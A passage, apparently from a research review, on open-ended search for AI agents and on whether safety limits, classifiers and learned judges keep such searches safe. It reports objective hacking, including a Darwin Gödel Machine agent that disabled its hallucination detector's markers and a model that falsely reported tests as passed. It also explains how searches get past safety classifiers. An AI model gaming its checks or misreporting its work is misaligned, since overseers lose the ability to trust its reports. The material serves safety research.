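These ancestors were weak, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in any of their agents. The run therefore contains no case of a dangerous agent leading to a safe and valuable one, and it supports the objection to safety limits only by analogy. The analogy holds only if the route to some valuable safe artifact passes through an unsafe one and no safe route is about as easy. This could happen. For example, an agent might first gain the ability to change any file on a computer, and a descendant might add the checks that make this ability safe.

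Covert, Lenski and colleagues ran a closer test in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013). They evolved digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and compete, and disallowed harmful mutations in some populations. The unrestricted populations became fitter, because later mutations sometimes combined with harmful ones to produce advances that were otherwise out of reach. In a blog post, Covert described these events as extremely rare but essential, since evolution can stall for very long periods without them. He added that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will turn out to be useful, so a designer could not simply exempt the useful ones from a constraint. However, a "harmful" mutation here is one that makes an organism worse at reproducing, not necessarily one that makes it dangerous to others.

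A constraint that excludes only the worst candidates may do little damage. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes a 30-step search for better software that AI agents use to carry out computer tasks. After step 10, the five lowest-scoring versions could no longer be used as parents for new versions. The search found its best version at step 24 by combining versions from steps 2 and 6. That version scored 50.2%, compared with 35.8% for the starting version. This was one run, and we don't know what the excluded versions might have led to.

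### Separating the inventor from the checker

The "impossible triangle" would be less of a problem if one part of a system could be bold while another kept it safe. Liu's teams of language models test this. One model proposes ideas with its randomness turned up, and another checks them with its randomness turned off. A third looks for ideas that are relevant to the goal but far from anything the team has discussed. Later teams inherit the rules that earlier teams drew from their failures.

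In the simulation, two targets lay far from conventional actions, with danger zones blocking the way. Liu ran each version of the team 20 times for 150 steps, with the same budget. The table shows the share of runs that reached each target, the average number of unsafe actions carried out, and the tokens (units of text that a model processes) used per discovery.

| Team | Harder target | Easier target | Unsafe actions carried out | Tokens per discovery |
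|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 95% | 100% | 0.0 | 72,180 |
| No checker | 25% | 25% | 28.6 | 74,325 |
| No proposer | 5% | 5% | 0.0 | 74,701 |
| Safety instructions only | 75% | 75% | 10.1 | 71,225 |
| Debate between similar agents | 10% | 10% | 0.0 | 121,508 |
| No inherited rules | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 83,060 |

Removing the checker made the team less safe and much less successful, at about the same cost per discovery. The debating agents were safe mainly because they attempted little. They proposed 3.1 unsafe actions per run, while the full team proposed 39.5, all of which its checker blocked. Removing the inherited rules did not change the number of unsafe actions carried out, but it raised the cost per discovery by 15%.

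Liu, who calls the work a pilot, concludes that exploration and safety can support each other, and suggests that each rejection pushes the team away from familiar ideas. The simulation's layout may explain the result better. Teams could reach both targets without any unsafe actions, so banning danger zones did not put any discovery out of reach. The checker also had a full specification of what was unsafe, which a designer usually lacks. Reaching one of two preset targets also does not show that a team can keep producing new things.

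The study also shows how constraints can become more restrictive over time. In a separate test on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, the checker blocked 4.8% of harmless commands. In another case, an inherited rule meant to prevent database deletions also blocked harmless attempts to read the database, which kept later teams from doing their work. Each team passes on its rules, so the set of forbidden actions grows until someone revokes a rule. Liu's system can retire low-risk rules after 100 safe trials, but a person must approve the removal of high-risk ones. In a search that never ends, mistaken rules could pile up faster than people can review them.

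### Barren space and promising paths

Some limits speed up a search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE that makes seven altered copies of a coding agent. It discards any copy that fails basic checks, such as whether the program runs and whether the changes stay within a permitted scope. It then combines compatible improvements from the rest into the next agent, which must pass stricter checks of the same kind. The search never tests its candidates on coding tasks.

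The starting agent averaged 62.7% across three benchmarks. ELITE raised the average to 76.1%, but without the checks it fell to 52.0%. The checks required a working program but not a better one, so weak agents could still serve as stepping stones. In one run, the score dropped twice on the way from 60.0% to 86.7%, and the system accepted both of the weaker agents. The researchers removed all the checks together, so the experiment does not show what the limit on permitted changes, the check most like a safety rule, contributed.

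A rough model shows when a limit pays for itself. Suppose a search can afford N tests, and without a limit it would spend a share u of them on forbidden candidates and their descendants. Let q be the number of new, safe artifacts found per test in that share, and p the number found per test elsewhere. If enforcing the limit uses a share k of the budget, the expected numbers of discoveries are

without the limit: N × [(1 − u) × p + u × q]

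with the limit: N × (1 − k) × p

The limit increases discoveries if u × (p − q) > k × p.

With u = 0.3, p = 0.1 and k = 0.05, a search of 1,000 tests makes 95 discoveries under the limit. If the forbidden region contains no discoveries (q = 0), the search would make 70 without the limit. If discoveries are twice as common there as elsewhere (q = 0.2), it would make 130, so the limit loses 35. The search makes the same number of discoveries with or without the limit when q ≈ 0.083.

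The walls of Lehman and Stanley's maze excluded barren space, while the hard ban on unplayable game maps sometimes kept the search from reaching distant playable ones. The model assumes that p stays the same under the constraint, but this fails once a search confined to a fixed region has filled it.

### Measuring the cost on a current system

Researchers could estimate u and q by running a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine with a safety check that labels unsafe agents but does not exclude them. After the run, they would trace the ancestors of every new and safe agent and count how many of these agents had an unsafe ancestor. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that an agent's own benchmark score does not always match its potential for further improvement, and rates an agent by the combined results of its descendants. Applying this rating to the unsafe agents, and counting only their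 safe descendants, would estimate what the search loses when a gate excludes them.

Ancestry alone could overstate the loss, because the search might have found the same design by a safe route. A controlled experiment would start from one saved archive and continue it in three ways, with equal budgets:

- *No gate.* The safety check labels agents but excludes none.
- *Safety gate.* Agents that fail the check cannot become parents.
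- *Random gate.* The check runs, but the system ignores its verdict and excludes the same share of agents at random.

The researchers would then compare how many distinct kinds of safe agent each version produced, and how well its best safe agent scored on unseen tasks. The gap between the safety gate and no gate measures how much the limit reduces each. If the safety gate does better than the random gate, the agents it excludes were less valuable to the search than average, and if it does worse, they were more valuable. Two of the versions would breed from agents that break the rules, so the experiment should use stand-ins for real safety rules that are harmless to break, such as never opening a marked file.

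This could cost much less than $22,000 a run. When Ren, Rong and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer, cheaper model, on a smaller set of tasks, each run cost about $45 and took about 43 hours. Ten runs of each version would cost about $1,350, plus the cost of the safety tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points between three runs on Polyglot. With that much variation, ten runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a difference of 3 points.

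The answer would apply only to one rule in one system. A ban on internet access might reduce novelty slightly in a search for agents that fix bugs in a local copy of a program, but greatly in a search for agents that do scientific research.

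## Whether the search for novelty defeats a built-in safety classifier

Barring unsafe artifacts from the archive and penalising them in the novelty score both depend on a *built-in safety classifier*, a program or model inside the search loop that labels each artifact safe or unsafe. These limits protect people only if the labels are right, and an open-ended search may be unusually good at producing artifacts that the classifier mislabels.

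A search for novelty could defeat a built-in safety classifier in two ways, which need different remedies. Without optimising against the classifier, the search may reach a *blind spot*, a region that the classifier's training examples don't cover, because the new artifacts are there. Alternatively, the classifier's verdict may help decide which artifacts reproduce. The search then optimises against the classifier and favours any artifact that the classifier rates as safe, correctly or not. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this *objective hacking*, where a system raises its measured score without solving the intended problem.

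### Wandering into a blind spot

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates in a round, of which 9,000 are familiar (they resemble past artifacts) and 1,000 are unfamiliar. In each group, 2% are unsafe. The classifier rejects no safe candidates, but it misses 1% of the familiar unsafe ones and 20% of the unfamiliar unsafe ones. Of the candidates that pass, the novelty rule then admits 2% of the familiar ones and 50% of the unfamiliar ones to the archive.

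| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe candidates | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Candidates that pass the classifier | 8,821.8 | 984 | 9,805.8 |
| Unsafe candidates that pass | 1.8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Candidates that enter the archive | 176.4 | 492 | 668.4 |
| Unsafe candidates that enter | 0.04 | 2 | 2.04 |

About 0.06% of the candidates that pass the classifier are unsafe (5.8 of 9,806), compared with about 0.3% of those that enter the archive (2 of 668). The novelty rule ignores safety, but it makes the unsafe share five times as large because it favours the candidates on which the classifier is least accurate.

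The classifier is still useful, since without it 2% of the new entries would be unsafe. The increase depends entirely on the gap between the two miss rates. If the classifier missed 1% of the unsafe candidates in both groups, the unsafe share would be 0.02% before and after the novelty rule.

The size of this gap in a real search depends partly on the behaviour descriptor, because an artifact can be new to the search but similar to the classifier's training examples. A robot that stops in a new corner of a maze gets a high novelty score, but a classifier based on force and speed will have been trained on thousands like it. The robot with the steel cable may get a low novelty score because its weight and speed are ordinary, even though it is unlike any of the training examples.

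### How the archive compounds the error

Because parents come from the archive, a mistake in one round affects later rounds. In the example, 74% of the new entries are unfamiliar, and their children are likely to be unfamiliar too. If half of the next 10,000 candidates were unfamiliar and nothing else changed, the unsafe share of new entries would rise from 0.30% to 0.39%.

Inheritance can have a much larger effect. If the next 10,000 candidates have parents drawn at random from the 668 entries, about 30 of them have an unsafe parent. Suppose half of these inherit the unsafe feature. The classifier missed that feature in the parent and will probably miss it in the child, so assume that all 15 pass. If the novelty rule admits half of the 15, the unsafe share of the new entries rises to about 1.4%. If the 15 resemble their parents so closely that the rule admits only 2%, the share is about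 0.35%.

The danger is greatest when an unsafe feature can persist while everything around it changes. A program that quietly leaks its user's data could gain a new function in every generation, earn a high novelty score each time and still leak data. As the archive gradually fills with such artifacts, similar ones become less novel by the search's measure, but they remain unlike the classifier's training data unless somebody retrains it.

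### When the verdict affects selection

Let r(x) be an artifact's true risk and e(x) the classifier's error, so that its estimate is r(x) + e(x). A search that penalises estimated risk then ranks artifacts by

ρ(x) − λ × r(x) − λ × e(x).

If λ is 5, an artifact gains 1.5 points when its true risk falls from 0.6 to 0.3. It gains the same amount if its true risk stays at 0.6 but the classifier wrongly estimates 0.3. The formula doesn't distinguish the two, so the result depends on which change is easier to make.

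A pass-or-fail ban creates less of this pressure, because an artifact gains nothing by looking safer than it needs to, but some pressure remains. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised their designers, includes an example. The researcher Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop their copying speed from improving. He paused the system at every mutation, timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

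The programs' copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then started to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. He switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. This helped, but some programs then performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

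A similar case involved GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. It scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others.

These cases show that objective hacking can happen without any intelligence or intent. We can't estimate from them how often it happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. Most of the searches that exploited loopholes had a goal or rewarded fast reproduction, so the cases are weak evidence about the search for novelty.

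In one anecdote, researchers used MAP-Elites, which searches for variety, to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. The search found movements that hit the box precisely enough to force the gripper open and hold the box, so the arm could again carry it to many places. The restriction failed because getting around it let the search reach many new outcomes.

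### Fooling image classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran one of the clearest early experiments on a search that optimises against a classifier. They used two neural networks, one that recognised handwritten digits and another that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. For each class, MAP-Elites kept the image that the network gave the highest confidence of belonging to that class. One version of the search changed individual pixels, and the other evolved formulas that draw regular patterns. The researchers hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures.

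| Type of image | Median confidence, digit network | Median confidence, photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pixels | 99.99% after 200 generations | 21.59% after 20,000 generations |
| Regular patterns | 99.99% after 200 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

The images that fooled the digit network looked nothing like digits. Many of the patterns that fooled the photograph network were meaningless to people, although the network's median confidence in them was similar to its confidence in natural photographs. Others, such as those labelled strawberry, bagel and computer keyboard, resembled their class once a viewer knew the label. The researchers submitted some of their evolved images to a juried art competition, which accepted them. The same selection rule therefore produced both real successes and nonsense, and the classifier's score did not separate them.

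Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because of how such networks divide up the space of possible images. In training, a network learns a border between two classes, but the region on each side may be far larger than the area that the training examples occupy. An image deep inside the "starfish" region can therefore receive high confidence even if it is very unlike any photograph of a starfish. This also supports the worked example's assumption that a classifier can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar artifacts. But the experiment selected images by their confidence scores, so the results don't show how often a search for novelty alone would find such images.

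These results are now mainly of historical interest. The photograph network was an early one whose top label was wrong for 42.6% of ordinary test images. Current searches often use language models as judges, which can read an artifact's code and explain their verdicts. But newer judges can be fooled too. Bradley, Dai and colleagues suspected that this happened to the language model that rated their texts.

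### The tool-use experiment

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a recent example. When the record of its work became very long, the underlying model sometimes stopped using its tools and made up results. In one case, it reported that a set of software tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a separate search of 150 iterations to fix this problem, and tested each agent on three coding tasks.

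The agent's code inserted special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran, so markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding this. Once the record was clean, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

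One agent scored 1.67 without bypassing the detector. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented tool use from the text. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped inserting the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool use, but the detector could no longer catch it.

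The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification. Objective hacking still happened, and it was more frequent when the agents could see the code. The researchers don't report rates for the two conditions, so we don't know how much hiding the detector helped. A simpler flaw was that the detector depended on signals produced by code the agents could edit. A record kept by the sandbox, outside the agents' reach, would have blocked this trick.

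The experiment shows that objective hacking can occur in a modern archive-based search, and that a dishonest agent can outscore an honest one. It doesn't show that the search for novelty caused the hacking, because the search rewarded the detector's score directly, and an ordinary search for the highest scorer would have done the same.

### Isolating the effect of novelty

No published experiment seems to separate the effect of seeking novelty from that of seeking a score. Research on AI agents that learn from experience comes close, but its explanations mostly concern usefulness. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, describes a possible mechanism in which repeatedly keeping changes that work locally makes an agent less safe if the selection rule omits relevant constraints. It does not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.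 *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* attributes much of the decline in safety it measured to experience that emphasises carrying out tasks.

A direct test would start three searches from the same archive, with the same classifier and the same model writing the variants:

- *Random selection.* The search admits candidates at random from those that pass the classifier.
- *Novelty.* The search admits the most novel candidates that pass.
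- *Classifier score.* The search admits the candidates that the classifier rates safest.

A slower, more accurate test, which none of the searches could use for selection, would then count the unsafe entries in each archive. If novelty search produced more of them than random selection, the difference would show how much drifting into the classifier's blind spots matters. A higher count from selecting on the classifier's score than from random selection would suggest objective hacking. The rules should again be harmless stand-ins.

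If the shares were 0.06% and 0.3%, as in the worked example, an archive of 5,000 entries would contain about 3 unsafe artifacts under random selection and 15 under selection for novelty. That difference would be large enough to detect, but not to measure precisely. The researchers should also repeat the test after many rounds, because one round cannot show the effect of inheritance.

### Hiding, multiplying and tightening the checks

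Hiding a check makes it harder to game, but the search can still game it without seeing its code, because the check's verdicts affect which artifacts survive. Ofria stopped relying on the separate test. Instead, he tracked how fast programs copied themselves along each line of descent and removed any that would have outpaced its ancestors. Designers could also run a second check that plays no part in selection. If the check inside the loop flags 0.1% of entries as unsafe and the outside check flags 3%, the search has probably found a blind spot in the inside check or a way to game it. This works best if the designers seldom act on the outside check's results, because each adjustment they make gives the search some information about that check.

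Using several checks helps if they make different mistakes. In the worked example, if three classifiers each missed 20% of unfamiliar unsafe candidates and their misses were independent, together they would miss 0.8%, and the unsafe share of the archive would fall from 0.3% to about 0.01%. If all three missed the same candidates, the unsafe share would stay at 0.3%.

Nguyen and colleagues found that classifiers' mistakes partly overlap. When two photograph networks differed only in their random starting values, about 64% of the images evolved to fool one received the same label from the other. For two networks with different designs, the figure was about 19%. They also evolved images against the average score of three networks with differing designs. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, and 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 90%. All three networks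 were trained on the same photographs, and averaging their scores was more lenient than requiring a high score from each. A stronger combination might use different kinds of checks, such as a scan for forbidden commands, a test of behaviour and a language model that reads the code.

A classifier can also be stricter with unfamiliar artifacts. Nguyen and colleagues suggested using a generative model, which estimates how likely an input is to occur, to discount confident verdicts on unlikely inputs. Such models could not handle large photograph collections in 2014, but they can now. Suppose the stricter rule cuts the miss rate for unfamiliar unsafe candidates from 20% to 5% but also rejects 30% of the safe unfamiliar ones. The unsafe share of the archive then falls to about 0.1%, but an open-ended search loses some of the novel artifacts its designer wants.

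People could instead review the most novel entries. In the example, they would read the 492 unfamiliar artifacts that enter the archive, which include nearly all of the unsafe ones. Catching 80% of the unsafe artifacts in this group would reduce the unsafe share to about 0.07%, close to its level before the novelty rule. At five minutes per artifact, the review would take 41 hours per round. The search already calculates a novelty score for each artifact, so ranking them for review needs no extra scoring, but the steel-cable robot might rank too low to be reviewed.

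Sheth and colleagues suggest layers of oversight, in which cheap monitors screen everything and escalate worrying cases to more capable or expensive supervisors. A monitor that escalates only what looks dangerous will miss the same dangers as a classifier, so it should also escalate some artifacts because they are new. Sheth and colleagues also warn that people struggle to judge complex artifacts. The 80% catch rate may therefore be too optimistic for the artifacts that matter most.

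### An overseer that learns from the search

Sheth and colleagues also propose, as a direction for research, overseers that evolve alongside the search, learn to judge new kinds of artifact, and update their own thresholds for uncertainty. They report no experiments. Researchers already use quality-diversity search to find weaknesses in AI models so that developers can repair them. A co-evolving overseer would make that repair continuous.

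Nguyen and colleagues collected the images that had fooled a network, added them to the training data as a separate "fooling" class, trained a new network and ran the search again. For networks trained on digits, they repeated this for 15 rounds, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training data, and the search still found new images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. For networks trained on photographs, a single round cut the median confidence in the images the search found from 88.1% to 11.7%.

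Although retraining succeeded with photographs, the new network put 45 of 70 recognisable images in the fooling class. People had evolved these images by choosing patterns they liked. The network had apparently learned to spot the style of images that this kind of search produces, which makes it harder to fool but also means it would reject good new images. A safety classifier retrained in the same way might learn to reject whatever the search makes.

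*Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* provides better evidence that retraining helps. The paper compares searches for card-game decks with and without a neural network that predicts each deck's score, running each version five times. MAP-Elites without a predictor reached a QD score of 137. With a network trained once on 10,000 random decks and then frozen, it reached only 195, because the search kept finding decks that the network wrongly rated as strong. With a network retrained on the decks that the search found, it reached 339. Even with a much simpler predictor, retraining raised the score to 276. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) reports the same pattern, in which a predictor gradually corrects its own errors.

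The choice of training examples seems to have mattered more than constant updating. A frozen network trained on a complete earlier search did better than one retrained during the search. For safety, designers could run a preliminary search in a sealed environment and train the classifier on its results before starting the real search. But the trained network still made many mistakes. When the researchers built an archive from its predictions and played the real games, only 44% of the decks kept their place in the archive.

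The card-game researchers could also check any deck by simulating 200 games, whereas in safety work somebody has to decide whether each artifact is harmful. If 0.3% of archive entries are unsafe, a team would have to label about 33,000 entries to find 100 of the classifier's mistakes.

### Cycling and forgetting

Retraining an overseer against a search that adapts to it is a form of competitive coevolution, in which two populations evolve against each other. Suppose a search has two ways of getting unsafe artifacts past the overseer, A and B. It relies on A until the designers retrain the overseer to catch A, then shifts to B until they retrain the overseer to catch B. If the overseer has meanwhile forgotten how to catch A, the search can return to A and the cycle starts again. Each retraining looks like progress because the overseer gets better at catching the current artifacts.

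Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, call such cycles the most common outcome of these experiments. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), cycles are more likely when strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An overseer with limited capacity could easily be in such a circle.

Keeping every past opponent and testing against all of them prevents forgetting, but it doesn't guarantee progress against new opponents. Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved this way did better against old opponents but were less effective overall than robots evolved without it. An overseer trained this way could become excellent at catching known tricks without getting any better at catching new ones.

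In each phase of Simione and Nolfi's own method, 10 robots evolve against 10 opponents selected from a population of 80. The algorithm then ranks the 80 original robots and the 10 evolved ones by their performance against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80. This removes robots that got better against the 10 training opponents but worse against the rest. With this method, predators and prey made progress over many generations. Designers could similarly train an overseer on some of the tricks that a search has found, and accept the new version only if it also does better on the others.

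Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a related safeguard into a system descended from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system evolves AI agents together with the AI evaluators that judge them. The search runs in stages, and one evaluator stays frozen throughout each stage while the search evolves challengers. At the end of the stage, a challenger replaces the frozen evaluator only if it scores higher on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. If the measured scores are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a new evaluator can be at most 4 points worse than the old one on those examples.

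After each replacement, the system discards every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores old agents when it needs them. The replacements come further and further apart to limit the number of rescorings. If each comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, a search of 10,000 evaluations needs at most 20,000 rescorings, while rescoring everything after every evaluation would take about 50 million.

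The evaluators measured performance rather than safety, but the results suggest that evolving the evaluator together with the agents need not make a search perform worse. On one coding benchmark, the best agent from such a search solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The system also corrected reviewers that were too lenient towards AI-written research papers. It kept the papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them, until the reviewers were equally strict with human and AI work.

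This last method would not transfer directly to safety, because 99.7% of the artifacts in the worked example's archive are safe. An overseer rewarded for rejecting whatever its predecessor accepted would learn to reject almost everything new, so somebody would first have to identify the unsafe entries. The fixed set of examples also covers only known harms, so an evaluator could score better on it at every stage and still miss a new kind of harm.

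Another option is to keep every past overseer and require each artifact to satisfy all of them. Old tricks would stay blocked, but false alarms would add up. If each overseer independently rejects 2% of safe artifacts, 20 of them together would reject about a third.

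## Whether a judge of interestingness carries human values

A safety classifier depends on someone deciding what counts as harm, whereas a model of interestingness learns what interests people from what they write. If it also learned human values from that writing, it would steer a search away from some harmful artifacts that nobody had thought to label. However, Sheth and colleagues warn that such judges may be misaligned with human values, and that a search may then produce artifacts that are novel but uninformative, misleading or repetitive.

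The disagreement is partly about the word "values", which can refer to three different things:

- *Taste* is a sense of what deserves attention.
- *Judgments of worth* concern whether something is good, for instance useful, true or well made.
- *Limits* concern what nobody should make or do, however interesting it is.

A toxicologist might find a new poison fascinating because it attacks the body in an unknown way, and still believe that nobody should publish the recipe. Repeating an old drug trial to check its result may be dull but worthwhile. A judge that perfectly matched people's sense of what is interesting could therefore steer a search towards the poison and away from the trial. Most direct comparisons of models and people measure whether they find the same things interesting. A few touch on what is worthwhile, and almost none measure agreement about what should be off limits.

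### How values could enter a judge

A language model learns first from a large body of text. Its developers then train it on people's preferences between answers and on rules about safety. Finally, the designer of a search writes the prompt that tells the model what to judge. Values could enter at any of these stages, with different effects on the judge's ratings.

If the judge learned what is interesting mainly from its training text, it should rate dangerous artifacts at least as highly as harmless ones that are equally new, because people write so much about poisons, crimes and disasters. It should also do best on subjects people have written a lot about.

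If later training matters most, the judge should mark down dangerous artifacts even when the prompt asks only about interest, and its tastes should be close to those that most raters share. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that acquires taste in later training, through reinforcement learning from a research community's feedback. The model's proposals earned higher ratings for potential impact than those of baseline models. But dangerous research can also have great impact, so a model could learn this kind of taste without learning any limits.

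If the prompt matters most, the ratings should change with its wording, and the judge will probably consider harm only when told to. The judge in OMNI-EPIC would then ignore harm, because its instructions list qualities such as novelty, fun and usefulness but not safety.

### Mathematics problems and theorems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with college-level experience of mathematics and 12 language models to rate competition problems for interest from 0 to 100. They compared average ratings using the squared correlation, which is 0 when two sets of ratings are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 between people and models, and was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group, so the best models predicted the average human rating about as well as other people did. The study used only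 18 problems, two of them controls such as "What is 28 + 13?", so a few obvious contrasts may account for much of the agreement.

The models matched people less well in other respects. Ratings of difficulty explained about half the variation in a typical person's ratings of interest (0.47), but at least 0.9 of the variation in the reasoning models' ratings, so a search steered by one of these models might simply favour harder problems. When 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated the importance of various reasons for finding a problem interesting, their answers to each question covered the whole scale, while most models gave only one or two different answers to each question in 50 attempts.

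Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested how well two methods predicted which theorems mathematicians had already singled out. Contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked theorems, list the main results of each file, curators keep lists of landmark theorems, and the community names some theorems. One method was a formula that combined measurable features, such as the length of the proof and the chain of earlier results it rests on. The other was a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, which read each theorem's statement and rated how significant mathematicians would consider it. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same field, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

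| Method | Main results of a file | Landmark lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Both together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the language model could also read the proofs, it equalled the formula on main results and named theorems and beat it on the landmark lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey, which fits the idea that much of a judge's taste comes from its training text. The model predicted which results authors would highlight in their introductions slightly better for 1,418 papers posted after its release than for older ones, so it was not just remembering particular papers.

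Models agree less with people outside mathematics. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.50 between people's ratings of how creative ideas were and the averaged ratings of six models. The squared correlation is 0.25, well below the lowest figure in the mathematics study. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's ratings of how surprising human-written stories were had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.01), which is discouraging for using a model to judge novelty.

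### Judging what machines have made

In an open-ended search, the judge mainly evaluates artifacts that the search has made, and agreement with people on human work may not carry over to these. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones, and asked 30 new participants to rate the rest without telling them where the problems came from. People found some of the problems engaging, but the model whose ratings came closest to theirs had a correlation of only 0.34, which was not statistically significant. Models that agreed well with people about human-written problems did not agree better about the model-written ones.

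Gangloff had a language model write close variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, for example by weakening or generalising them. With trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original above all its variants only 45% of the time, compared with 26% for random choice. A search that generates many small variations needs to make this kind of distinction.

The judge was also little better than chance at predicting which definitions mathematicians would list as important, scoring 0.549. How often later results used a definition was a better predictor, at 0.677, but this information isn't available when a search first produces the definition. This supports Cao and Yang's argument that nobody can properly judge a new concept until people have used it for a while. A judge that can't yet tell whether a new concept is worthwhile is probably also a poor guide to the harm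 the concept could do.

### Whose taste

"Human taste" could mean the taste of one group, an average, or the whole range of people's tastes. Gangloff found that taste in mathematics is largely shared. A single set of feature weights kept between 91% and 99% of its power to predict each Mathlib group's choices. Individual authors had small but stable preferences of their own. He cautions that people in one culture may agree because they learned together to value the same things.

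In other areas people differ more, and models seem to reproduce the differences poorly. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences on answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Models' ratings followed the human average less closely where people disagreed, and models also did worse where people thought the answers were about equally good.

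Even a judge that predicted the average rating perfectly would lose information about how much raters disagree. Suppose half the raters give an image 5 out of 5 and the other half give it 1, while everybody gives a second image 3. Both images average 3, so a search that keeps only images averaging at least 3.5 discards both, even though half the raters gave the first one the top score.

Jiang and colleagues also found that models give similar answers to the same request. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models and measured similarity on a scale where identical answers score 1. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

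Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures need a better baseline. The original study compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are still unusually similar, but much less so than the first comparison suggested. There is also no matching set of human answers, which may be similar to each other too, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

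Models that write similar ideas don't necessarily rate the same ideas highly, but many searches use a language model both to propose ideas and to judge them. If the proposer and judge share narrow preferences, the judge won't correct the proposer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the strongest rewordings of the request cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

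*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured taste by comparing AI research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Agents built on six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature published up to the end of 2025. On the works they cited, the proposals matched the human papers about 26% as well as those papers matched one another, and on ideas the figure was 18%. Agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches.

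A low match could also mean that the agents found good ideas people had missed, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals with no human counterpart did worst, which suggests they were mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people writing in 2026 could respond to results that appeared after the agents' literature ended. It also tests what models propose, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they judge.

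### Picbreeder without the people

Picbreeder was a website where visitors evolved images between 2008 and about 2016. A visitor started from a random image or one that someone else had published, looked at altered copies, picked the ones they liked, and repeated this until they had an image to publish. No formula defined a good image, so the archive reflected many people's tastes.

For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models (mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro), which process both images and text. In each session, a model chose a starting point, selected parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations, and then published one image. Its instructions described the site but set no goal. Separate copies of the model rated the published images. The researchers ran each version six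 times for 2,000 sessions and compared the archives with 9,758 images from the original site.

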